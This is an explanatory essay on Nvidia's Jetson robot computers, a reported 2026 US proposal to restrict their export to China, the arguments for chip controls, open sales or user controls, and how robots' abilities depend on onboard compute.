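# Edge inference chips in robots and the case for and against export controls

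## Robot computers, US chip export rules and the 2026 proposal

Robots, drones and other machines that act on their own usually carry a small computer that runs their AI models. The best-known family of these computers is Jetson, from the American chip designer Nvidia. US export controls on AI chips date from 2022 and target the much larger processors in data centres, so companies in China can still buy most Jetson products without a US licence. But US officials are considering tighter export rules for Jetson, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (30 November 2026). They have not decided which models to cover, or whether to cover any. Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin are among the products that could be covered.

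The report is only a few short paragraphs long, and its writer, Elias Mercer, cites no official, named or unnamed, no document and no earlier story in another outlet for the central claim. By 5 December, no original report and no confirmation from the government or Nvidia had come to light. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls for more than three hours on 3 December, but its notice did not list Jetson. In *3시간 청문회에도 엔비디아 반도체 우회수출 의혹 여전*, written for ZDNet Korea, 권 (2026) reported that the questions still open afterwards were about leaked secrets, the rerouting of chips through a Singapore company and the handling of export controls.

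The lack of a published draft is weak evidence that no restriction is planned, because the Commerce Department can restrict a product without publishing one. In April 2025, for example, the government informed Nvidia that its H20 data-centre chip now needed a licence for export to China. The evidence suggests only that someone in the administration is probably discussing the idea.

Even the proposal's scope is unclear. The name "Jetson Nano" literally refers to a hobbyist board from 2019 that performs about half a trillion operations per second, too few for any plausible limit on computing power to cover. Either Mercer means the newer Orin Nano, or officials have in mind a rule that is not based on speed. Engineers build prototypes with Jetson modules, but manufacturers also ship the same modules inside finished machines, so EconoTimes is only half right to place Jetson on "the development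 side of robotics". A rule on laboratory kits would be much narrower than a rule on components.

### What a robot computer is

AI computing has two phases, training and inference. In training, a developer uses huge amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of linked processors weeks or months. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the model turns a new input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a steering command.

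Inference can run in a data centre, which sends the answer back over a network, or on the device itself. Engineers call the second option "edge" computing because the device sits at the outer edge of the network. A drone needs it when radio jamming cuts its connection, and a walking robot needs it because it could fall before an answer arrives over the network. These needs create demand for edge inference chips, or robot chips for short, which are processors that run a trained model within the power budget of a battery.

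Nvidia sells Jetson mainly as a module, a small board that plugs into a larger board designed by the robot maker. The Orin Nano and Orin NX modules measure about 70 by 45 millimetres, smaller than a bank card. Each carries one main chip, its memory and the circuits that supply power. The main chip has ordinary processor cores that run the operating system and control software, and a graphics processor that does most of the AI arithmetic. The two share the module's memory. A developer kit is a module already mounted on a board with ports and a fan.

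Sellers rate these chips in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. For floating-point work the equivalent unit is the teraflop. The rating depends on the length of the numbers, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter ones. Nvidia rates its Orin modules in 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) and the newer Thor generation in 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4), so the two ratings are not directly comparable. Developers often round a model's weights for inference from 16 bits each to 8 or even 4. This reduces accuracy somewhat but saves memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so rounding can determine whether it fits on a small module.

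The headline figures also assume a "sparse" model. Nvidia's chips can skip half the multiplications if the developer has first set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, and Nvidia includes the skipped multiplications in its figures. A model without that preparation is "dense" and runs at half the advertised rate. US export law counts dense operations, so anyone comparing an advertised sparse figure with a legal threshold has to halve it first.

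The table gives Nvidia's published figures for the Orin modules and the T5000, using the version of each with the most memory. Prices are per module at launch, for orders of a thousand. Nvidia announced the T3000 and T2000 in July 2026 and plans to ship them in the first quarter of 2027. Their figures come from 박 (2026), *엔비디아, 차세대 로봇용 AI 컴퓨터 공개…휴머노이드 시장 공략*, a report for the Korean outlet iNews24. A dash marks a value missing from the report.

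| Module | Headline performance | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 67 TOPS (INT8, sparse) | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | $299 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 157 TOPS (INT8, sparse) | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W | $599 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 275 TOPS (INT8, sparse) | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | $1,599 |
| Jetson T5000 (Thor) | 2,070 teraflops (FP4, sparse) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | $2,999 |
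| Jetson T3000 (Thor) | 865 teraflops (FP4) | – | – | about half the T5000's | – |
| Jetson T2000 (Thor) | 400 teraflops (FP4) | 16 GB | – | – | – |

The T5000 is rated at seven and a half times the speed of the AGX Orin, but much of that gap comes from the change of number format. The T5000 performs about 517 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, a little under four times the AGX Orin's 138 trillion. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from its memory, grew by only a third.

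For many models, memory bandwidth limits speed more than arithmetic does. A language model has to read all its weights from memory for every word or word fragment it produces. A model with 3.5 gigabytes of weights can therefore produce at most 58 fragments a second on the AGX Orin, 78 on the T5000 and 29 on the Orin Nano, however fast the chips do arithmetic.

A module's performance can also change after it leaves the factory. In December 2024 Nvidia released software that let the same Orin Nano hardware run at a higher clock speed and draw more power, which raised its rating from 40 TOPS to 67. Nvidia is improving the bottom of its range as well as the top. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Nvidia unveils Jetson Orin Nano 2 for edge AI robots and drones* that the company introduced a faster entry-level module for robots, drones and vision systems, the Jetson Orin Nano 2, in August 2026.

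These figures are small compared with those of a data-centre processor. Nvidia's H200 reads its memory at 4,800 gigabytes a second, nearly 18 times the T5000's rate, and draws up to 700 watts. It also exchanges data with neighbouring processors at up to 900 gigabytes a second, which lets thousands of them train one model together. A Jetson has no comparable link, and no laboratory would train a leading model on a rack of Jetsons.

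Outside China, Nvidia's main rivals in robot chips are Qualcomm, with its Dragonwing processors; AMD, with its embedded Ryzen and Versal lines; and the Israeli firm Hailo. Chinese suppliers include Huawei, with its smallest Ascend chips; Rockchip, which sells low-cost chips; and D-Robotics, an offshoot of the car-chip company Horizon Robotics.

### How an export control works

In most cases, a US export control requires an exporter to apply for a licence before shipping a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, maintains the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive goods by their technical features and sorts them into numbered entries. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product's entry and the destination country. Advanced AI chips have their own entry, 3A090, which defines them mainly by a calculated measure of processing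 power.

BIS can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. For some goods and countries it announces in advance that it will presume refusal, so the licence requirement works as a ban. The government can also charge for access. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, but only to "approved customers" and with a 25% surcharge, according to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. "Restricting Jetson" could therefore mean anything from a routine licence application to a ban, and EconoTimes does not specify which.

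Goods that no entry restricts for a given country can normally go there without a licence, but the buyer or the purpose of the sale can still make one necessary. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, institutes and people it regards as a security risk, and a seller generally needs a licence to supply them with any product under US jurisdiction, even a $299 module. An exporter who knows that a part will go into a Chinese missile must also apply for a licence, however slow the part is. These end-user and end-use controls already apply to Jetson, and a new rule would add to them.

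Samsung makes the Orin chips in South Korea, but they are still subject to US export rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant with American equipment. The rules also cover resales, so a distributor in Singapore who resells a controlled chip to China needs the same licence as a seller in California. A foreign machine containing controlled American parts can also fall under the rules if those parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25%. If BIS controlled Jetson modules, a German or Korean robot maker with customers in China would have to calculate that share for every model it sells.

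Foreign companies take this seriously because BIS can fine them or cut them off from American goods. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that when the department issued a new rule on data-centre chips in November 2026, Nvidia warned its customers abroad that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

### Why robot chips came up in late 2026

Since October 2022, officials have expanded the controls mostly to close gaps left by earlier rules. That month the Biden administration issued a broad set of rules meant to stop China's chip industry from advancing, and by the following June officials were considering a lower limit on computing power (Malay Mail, 2023). *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips* describes how Nvidia launched the H20, a slowed-down chip that complied with the rules, in late 2023, and how the government required a licence for it in 2025,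 which Nvidia said cost it $5.5 billion in revenue. The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the controls. It announced early in 2025 that it would undo Biden-era chip controls, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*, and it later allowed exports of the H200. But by June 2026 its officials feared that Chinese firms were buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad, and they issued guidance to stop it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*.

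Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, faces allegations of ties to Chinese intelligence and of passing restricted Nvidia chips on to China. Huang resigned from Nvidia over a relationship with one of its former executives and returned on 23 November. On the same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese group Alibaba on its export-control list, according to *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화* (박, 2026). The diversion claims remain unproven. On 29 November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls if chips had in fact reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

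Sources told Caputo and Curi (*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, 2026) that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's China sales three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled them. Five days after that story, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued what Dille (*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026) calls the first policy response to the scandal. The new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and adds a licence requirement for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The five are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal passage in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting over the internet the chips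 they may not import, a gap described in McQue (*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

Nvidia also made concessions. In November it said it would stop selling some data-centre chips to China, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reported. On 30 November it told AI-focused cloud companies outside the US to adopt its location-tracking system, which according to 박 already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. 박 describes no similar tracking for modules, and a part inside a drone is much harder to track than a rack that stays in one building.

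All these measures concern data-centre chips. Nobody in the affair has alleged that Megaspeed or anyone else smuggled Jetsons, and most Chinese buyers would have no reason to smuggle them, since they can order them legally. The affair therefore gives no reason to control robot chips, but it has changed the politics. EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026) summarises an interview in which Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics argued that tighter limits on chip exports to China have become more likely both at the White House and in Congress. Congress could use the annual defence bill to pass such limits. White House officials sent comments on possible export-control measures for the bill in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*.

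In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications equipment in the US, banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots on national security grounds. The ban targeted China, and Beijing called it protectionism, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Investigators have also found Jetson modules in Russian weapons. Officials who consider Chinese humanoids too risky to import may also object to supplying American chips for them, but this is a guess about the administration's reasoning, because EconoTimes reports no motive.

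## The positions: control the chips, leave them free, or control their users

The US government has three broad options for Jetson and similar products. It can require a licence for every sale to China (chip controls). It can leave the chips uncontrolled (open sales). Or it can allow ordinary sales but block sales to particular buyers, above all the Chinese military and the dealers who supply it (user controls).

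Few people have argued for any of these positions with robot chips in mind. Most of the lawmakers, former officials and executives in the debate have discussed only data-centre chips, and some of their arguments apply to robot chips much better than others.

### Control the chips

The case for chip controls has four premises:

1. AI becomes military power through machines that act on their own, such as drones and armed robots.
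2. American companies lead in the chips that run these machines, and Chinese robot makers rely on them.
3. China's civil and military robot programmes share suppliers, so the armed forces can get whatever civil firms can buy.
4. Controls do the most damage early, while substitutes are immature.

If all four hold, the US should restrict robot chips for the whole of China, and soon.

The closest public statement of this view is in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), by the bipartisan House Select Committee on China. The committee complained that the controls leave out "even the leading-edge AI chips currently powering China's rapid progress in robotics" and urged the US and its allies to close this gap and several others. But its recommendations deal with chipmaking machines, data-centre chips, cloud access and smuggling, and include no rule for robot chips.

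Chinese military writers connect autonomy with military power. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Chinese strategists expect a phase of "intelligentization", in which AI lets weapons operate autonomously and speeds up targeting. *Embodied AI*, Sobolik's 2025 paper for the Hudson Institute think tank, collects similar statements about humanoid robots. Wang Yonghua, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), called humanoids "more suitable for replacing humans to complete complex tasks" than other unmanned systems. Researchers at the China Association for Science and Technology wrote in 2023 that one humanoid could do little in an attack but large groups could do far more. Another analyst described casualties in street fighting as the biggest obstacle to taking Taiwan. These statements show interest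 but don't establish that working weapons exist, and Sobolik notes that attack drones in 2025 still depended mainly on human guidance.

The argument for controlling data-centre chips needs an extra step. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses Chinese military purchasing documents to show that the PLA deploys AI models from commercial laboratories, and infers that limiting those laboratories' computing power would eventually slow the PLA too. A robot chip is inside the machine itself, so the military connection is more direct, but it is less clear how much the machine would lose without that particular chip.

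The evidence that Chinese robot makers rely on American chips is weaker. When the US first restricted Nvidia's data-centre chips in 2022, The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted that many robot makers around the world used Jetson, which the restrictions did not cover. One unnamed industry source told the publication that Chinese robot companies could be in bad shape if later bans reached less powerful processors, but that opinion is more than four years old. EconoTimes adds that a company leaving Jetson would have to revise its software, re-optimise its models and repeat its testing, and that Chinese alternatives may be slower.

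Sobolik wants export controls on the humanoid robot parts for which China depends on the West. He names ball screws, which turn rotation into straight-line movement, and sensors. His advice on chips concerns data-centre processors. Jetson would meet his criterion if Chinese robot makers depend on it, but this is an inference from his argument, not something he proposes.

The usual example of a shared supplier is Unitree, a company in Hangzhou that makes humanoid and four-legged robots. The House Select Committee on China's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth, Secretary Lutnick, and Chairman Carr*, from May 2025, sets out the evidence. Unitree operates in a zone that China has designated for "military-civil fusion", its policy of sharing technology between civil firms and the armed forces. The company has sold robots to two universities known for weapons research and supplied others to the police.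 In 2024, a Unitree robot carrying a rifle appeared in a joint exercise between China and Cambodia.

Unitree also launched a research robot with Nvidia in June 2026 that combines Unitree's H2 humanoid with Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer, according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026). So one company serves civil and military customers, but this does not prove that the same chip reaches both. The robot with the rifle was dog-like, while the H2 system is for researchers at places such as Stanford University.

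The House Select Committee on China cites chipmaking equipment as evidence for acting early. Since 2019 an arrangement between Washington and the Netherlands has denied China extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on chips. The committee says this policy is why China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. The US did not apply countrywide controls to an older type of lithography machine, and China's share of the Dutch manufacturer ASML's sales of that type rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Anthropic, an American AI developer, made a similar case for controlling data-centre chips in April 2025, writing that the window for controls "is now—not later" because Chinese chips still lagged far behind.

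The lithography comparison makes chip controls look easier to enforce than they are. Only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, which are enormous and need constant servicing. Jetson modules are small and cheap, and distributors sell them around the world.

Members of both parties in Congress support tight controls on data-centre chips. At the Senate Banking Committee's December hearing, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the US. Representative Brian Mast has proposed that Congress review sales to adversaries if the processors are at least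 as capable as Nvidia's H20 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*).

Former officials and policy experts have been just as critical of selling advanced AI chips to China, though none of those quoted here was talking about robot chips. Matt Pottinger, a White House adviser on Asia in Trump's first term, said the administration was on the "wrong track" when it approved sales of the H200, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) quotes Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, who compared supplying China with cutting-edge AI chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race".

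Their reasoning is hard to extend to robots because the existing controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, are meant to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. That takes enormous numbers of chips working together, and Jetsons lack the fast links to do it. Keeping them out of China would therefore do almost nothing to limit its large-scale computing. Supporters would have to justify controlling Jetsons as a way to keep parts out of weapons and away from the industry that could build them.

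The scarcity argument against selling data-centre chips to China also applies poorly to robot chips. The House Select Committee on China objects that every H200 sold to China uses up memory and packaging capacity that American data centres need. Jetson modules use ordinary low-power memory instead of the stacked memory in an H200, so they compete much less directly for those supplies.

Critics of chip controls say a ban would push China into making its own robot chips. Supporters can reply that China intends to do that anyway. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* summarises arguments on both sides, including that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and pushes out foreign firms as Chinese ones improve. If American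 sales will end once Chinese chips are good enough, continuing them would bring only a few more years of revenue, and the US would give up its chance to slow China in the meantime.

Supporters can also argue that a ban could work even if some chips were smuggled. Smugglers might supply a laboratory with a few dozen modules, but a factory that makes thousands of robots needs steady deliveries, software updates and technical support. This argument is plausible but untested, because Chinese robot makers have never faced such a ban. If it is right, a ban would probably hurt large civil manufacturers more than a small weapons programme.

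### Leave the chips free

Supporters of open sales argue that robot chips are cheap, small and widely sold, so the US government would struggle to keep them out of China. Useful autonomy also needs little computing power, so an army that lost access to the best module could use a worse one. A ban would give Chinese chip designers a protected home market, and American firms would lose their standing as the default platform for robotics. If they are right, a ban would hurt the US a lot and the PLA very little, so the US should keep selling.

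The premise about computing power is specific to robot chips. The best-known defenders of chip sales rarely need it because they mostly discuss data centres, where customers want as much computing power as they can get. Their main arguments are about market share and dependence.

Nvidia's chief executive is the most prominent of them. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, gave the Senate Banking Committee three principles on 3 December. He said that the US "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", that it should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, and that open models are important to its freedom to innovate. He accepted that the government sets policy and that Nvidia must comply fully. He did not mention robots or Jetson in the statement or ask the senators to allow more sales to China.

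Of his principles, the one about American technology matters most for Jetson. "AI infrastructure" usually means data centres, but the same reasoning would favour having the world's robots run on American chips too. The principle of serving America first is a reason to ration scarce, top-end processors, but it gives little reason to hold back a mass-market module.

Nvidia's partnership with Unitree shows how Nvidia benefits from being the default platform. China Daily reports that the research package includes Nvidia's AI models for humanoids and its simulation systems as well as the Jetson computer. Unitree supplies the body, and a Singapore company, Sharpa, supplies the hands. A laboratory that develops its robot on this system will write software for Nvidia's chips, which gives it a reason to buy them again. If Chinese robot makers switched to another chip, Nvidia would lose some of the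 developers who make its platform attractive, including some outside China.

In November, Nvidia decided to stop selling China the data-centre chips that the US government had approved. Harvey Jones, the company's first chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The decision makes Nvidia a weaker advocate for open sales, because it can hardly insist that American leadership depends on sales it has given up. The company could still argue that robot chips are different.

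Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that if the US cuts off China's supply of American-designed chips, China will get better at developing its own and American leadership will weaken. The commentary is mainly about data-centre chips, but it also calls for the US to become the world's "supplier of choice for AI data center chips and edge devices". Jetson is an edge device, so applying the argument to robot chips takes very little inference.

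Even John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, accepts part of the argument for selling chips to China. In Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025), he proposed basing the limit on American chips on what Chinese companies can make themselves. Sales within that limit would let US companies "retain market share, shape software ecosystems and set global AI norms" without giving the PLA hardware far better than China's own. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* adds a second limit, capping China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's.

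Moolenaar was talking about data-centre chips, but the comparison with Chinese products would also work for robot chips. It would allow sales of any module that Chinese factories can roughly match. The cap on total computing power would make little sense for chips spread across millions of machines.

The American robot industry has been more vocal about imports than about chip exports. The Association for Advancing Automation, an industry body, reviewed 31 research papers led by US universities that used humanoid or four-legged robots and found that 28 used Unitree's, according to KrASIA's *US robot curbs lay bare industry's dependence on Chinese parts*. Burnstein, who speaks for the association, said some American startups "depend on these less expensive products coming from other countries". He was objecting to import curbs, but a chip ban that made Unitree's robots worse or more expensive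 could hurt the same laboratories and startups.

The strongest objection to open sales is that China will not stay dependent. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) argues that China gives foreign firms access to its market only until it has acquired their technology and can push them out. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) found that H200 sales did not appear to be changing China's drive to build its own AI hardware and software. They cite reports that China approved some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese ones.

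The best reply to this comes from the same memo, in which Tang and Tran warn that controls may "compress the period of interdependence that gives those controls leverage". They do not discuss Jetson, but the same logic applies to it. The US can threaten to cut off robot chips only while Chinese companies still use them, and it could no longer make that threat after carrying it out. The threat may therefore be more useful if the US saves it for a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, than if it imposes the controls now.

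But the threat of a ban can speed up buyers' switch to substitutes before any ban takes effect. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that Chinese opponents of buying the H200 cite the H20 as proof that the US can quickly withdraw access it has granted. Chinese robot makers could draw the same lesson from news that officials are considering rules for Jetson. If they do, holding the ban in reserve would preserve less leverage than supporters of that approach hope.

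### Control users and uses

Most Chinese buyers of robot chips probably make civilian products such as warehouse robots, inspection drones and teaching kits. Supporters of user controls therefore argue that the US should keep selling to them and refuse only military buyers and buyers known to divert chips. Their argument also assumes that officials can identify the dangerous buyers, and that refusing them would bring most of the benefits of a ban with a fraction of the harm.

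US law already treats most Jetson products roughly this way. Supporters of user controls therefore want more names on the Entity List, better checks by sellers and more prosecutions, rather than a new entry on the control list.

Nvidia has endorsed vetting the buyers of data-centre chips. When the government approved H200 exports, the company praised sales to "approved commercial customers, vetted by the Department of Commerce", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Since the Megaspeed affair, White House adviser Kevin Hassett has also promised more rigorous procedures for sales of the next generation of advanced chips, Bloomberg reported. Neither Nvidia nor Hassett was talking about robot chips, and vetting the buyer of every $299 module would take much more work relative to the value of the sale.

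Some members of Congress already support user controls on at least one robot maker. In May 2025, all 24 members of the House Select Committee on China asked the administration to consider putting Unitree on the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Robotics Firm Unitree May Belong on BIS Entity List, Other Lists* (2025). They also suggested adding it to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Putting Unitree on the Entity List would restrict Nvidia's sales to it, but its Chinese competitors could keep buying from Nvidia.

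*Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), discusses whether the government should use chip controls only as a narrow national-security tool or also to steer the economy, a question that arose over the H200. Someone who prefers the narrow use on principle has a reason to act against military buyers of robot chips and a reason not to hold back China's whole robot industry.

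Huang's Senate statement supports this position more than it supports open sales. He called the diversion of chips to China unacceptable and listed new safeguards, including a chief compliance officer, a vice president for global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. In a separate announcement, NVIDIA promised closer oversight of how customers buy, deploy and access its technology worldwide. But Huang admitted that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership between industry and government.

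The main objection is that nobody can check what happens to a chip once it is in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warned that Chinese companies can easily pass chips to one another and that shell companies can hide the real buyer. Its example is Sophgo, which Huawei probably used as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calls verifying users and uses after export "nearly impossible".

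The government's H200 policy relies on such promises. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, exporters must certify that the chips will have no military or intelligence use and that their customers check their own users. Chris McGuire, who according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council, has criticised reliance on these certificates.

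All these warnings are about data-centre chips, and the problem is worse for robot chips because they are harder to track. American Compass goes further, arguing that the distinction between civil and military buyers matters little for a technology that serves both.

The US rejected user controls for data-centre chips in 2022. Officials told Nvidia that a new licence rule addressed the risk of "military end use" in China, The Robot Report noted. That risk concerned certain users, but the rule applied to every Chinese buyer of the A100 and H100.

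Supporters of user controls point out that a ban on all of China also requires checks on buyers. If any company in Malaysia or Turkey can order Jetsons, someone has to find out whether the real customer is Chinese. That is easier than finding out whether a Chinese customer is military, but the Megaspeed allegations suggest that it is not easy. User controls can also work without catching every sale, because a dealer who knowingly supplies a listed company risks prosecution, and a military buyer has to pay middlemen and put up with delays. Supporters conclude that some chips would reach prohibited buyers under either policy, but that user controls would do far less harm to lawful trade.

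Requiring chips to report their location, which CNAS suggests as a partial remedy, could help only a little. Tang and Tran found that early versions are accurate only to within a few hundred miles. That may be enough to show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not to tell a robot factory from the army base next to it. A drone that is switched off or has no network connection could not report its location.

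User controls can also turn into a ban if buyers have to prove that they are not military, because very few sales will then go ahead. Most sales will go ahead if BIS has to prove that a buyer is military. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army*, Moolenaar called for rigorous enforcement of the no-military-use condition on the H200 "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether". A rule that strict for Jetson would have much the same effect as controlling the chips themselves, though the paperwork would differ.

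### The questions on which they part

Supporters of the three positions mostly agree that the PLA should not get American technology that makes it much stronger. They disagree about five questions, and most of these are factual:

1. **Dependence on the chip.** How much of a robot's or weapon's ability comes from the chip on board, and how much from its software, sensors and mechanical parts? If a slow chip is enough for military purposes, denying China the fast ones achieves little.
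2. **Fit of the rules.** Can a rule pick out the robot chips that matter? The existing measures suit data-centre processors, and a lower limit on computing power might also catch chips for cars, cameras and laptops.
3. **Enforceability.** Could the US keep small, cheap modules away from buyers who want them badly? The answer may differ for a weapons workshop that needs hundreds and a robot manufacturer that needs hundreds of thousands.
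4. **Substitutes.** How good are Chinese robot chips, and how long would a robot maker need to switch to them? Chip controls gain most if the answer is several years. If it is several months, a ban mainly transfers customers to Chinese suppliers.
5. **Cost.** What would Nvidia, American robot makers and their customers lose, and what could China do in return? Even a ban that worked could be a mistake if China answered by withholding something that American industry needs more.

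## How far a robot's abilities depend on the chip it carries

The memory of a robot's chip limits how large an AI model the robot can hold, and the chip's speed limits how often the robot can update its decisions. Some tasks need far less than either limit allows. A program that follows one object across a camera image may have a few million weights, while a model that handles unfamiliar objects on request has billions. How much a ban on fast chips would weaken a robot therefore depends on the robot's task and on how much computing its maker can move to a server or save with better software.

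### Why robots compute on board

A robot repeatedly reads its sensors, computes a response and sends commands to its motors. Each pass through this loop has to finish before the next one is due, so a loop that runs 1,000 times a second allows one millisecond per pass, while one that runs ten times a second allows 100 milliseconds.

Sending data to a server and back uses up part of the time a robot has to react. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, a modelling study from Nvidia, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) assumed one-way delays of 2.5 milliseconds for the newest WiFi, 10 for 5G, 25 for 4G and 100 for the link to a distant data centre. Excluding computing, a round trip over that WiFi takes 5 milliseconds, which is all the time available in a control loop that runs 200 times a second. A round trip over 5G takes 20 milliseconds, which is too slow for keeping a robot upright but leaves plenty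 of time for decisions made ten times a second.

Connections also drop. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) argues that a short average delay is not enough for a moving robot, which can send a request from a spot with good coverage and be in a dead zone when the answer is due. A warehouse owner can fix dead zones with more antennas, but an army also faces an opponent who can jam the link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming can cut a drone off from the server that makes its decisions, and even without jamming, the drone's own transmissions can give away its position.

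In *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget*, Singh, Samuel and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed robot with three ordinary cameras that each take ten pictures a second. The uncompressed video comes to about 220 megabits a second, more than ten times the 4G upload speed that Jiang and colleagues assume. Compression shrinks the stream greatly but takes time and discards detail, and a fleet of robots has to share the same network.

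Battery life is the reason to make a robot's onboard computer a low-power one. In *EagleVLA*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared computers on robots with a 500-watt-hour battery and found that the battery lasted only a sixth as long with an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, as with a Jetson Orin. Small drones and walking robots therefore depend most on chips like Jetson, while a truck or a boat has power to spare and could carry the desktop card.

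### The layers of a robot's software

Current robots split the work among several programs that run at different speeds. Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, has described its arrangement in some detail.

The fastest layer keeps the robot balanced and moves its joints. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a learned whole-body controller that was trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. According to a summary of *Introducing Helix 02*, this controller has only 10 million weights and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second.

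An action model above it turns camera images into target positions for the limbs. In Figure's *Helix*, the predecessor of Helix 02, the action model has 80 million weights and runs 200 times a second. The slowest layer is a planner with 7 billion weights that interprets the scene and the spoken instruction seven to nine times a second. It condenses this interpretation into one list of numbers. The action model uses the latest list without waiting for a new one.

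Many laboratories combine the planner and the action model in a single vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands. A VLA typically has half a billion to 8 billion weights and runs a few times a second, while simple motor controllers carry out its commands.

The balance controller has to stay on the robot because no wireless network is fast enough for it. The planner can tolerate a delay of a few hundred milliseconds and is the easiest layer to move to a server. Developers differ on where to run the action model. *F2F-AP* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm whose action model ran five times a second on a desktop graphics card, while a Jetson Orin on the robot controlled the body.

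Splitting a single VLA between robot and server works only if little data has to cross the network. Jiang and colleagues modelled a split in which the server interprets the scene and sends its full intermediate results to the robot. The transfer alone took 258 milliseconds over 5G, so running everything on the robot's Thor module was faster. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) proposes a different split. The server supplies context that may be slightly out of date, and a small action model on the robot combines it with the current camera view.

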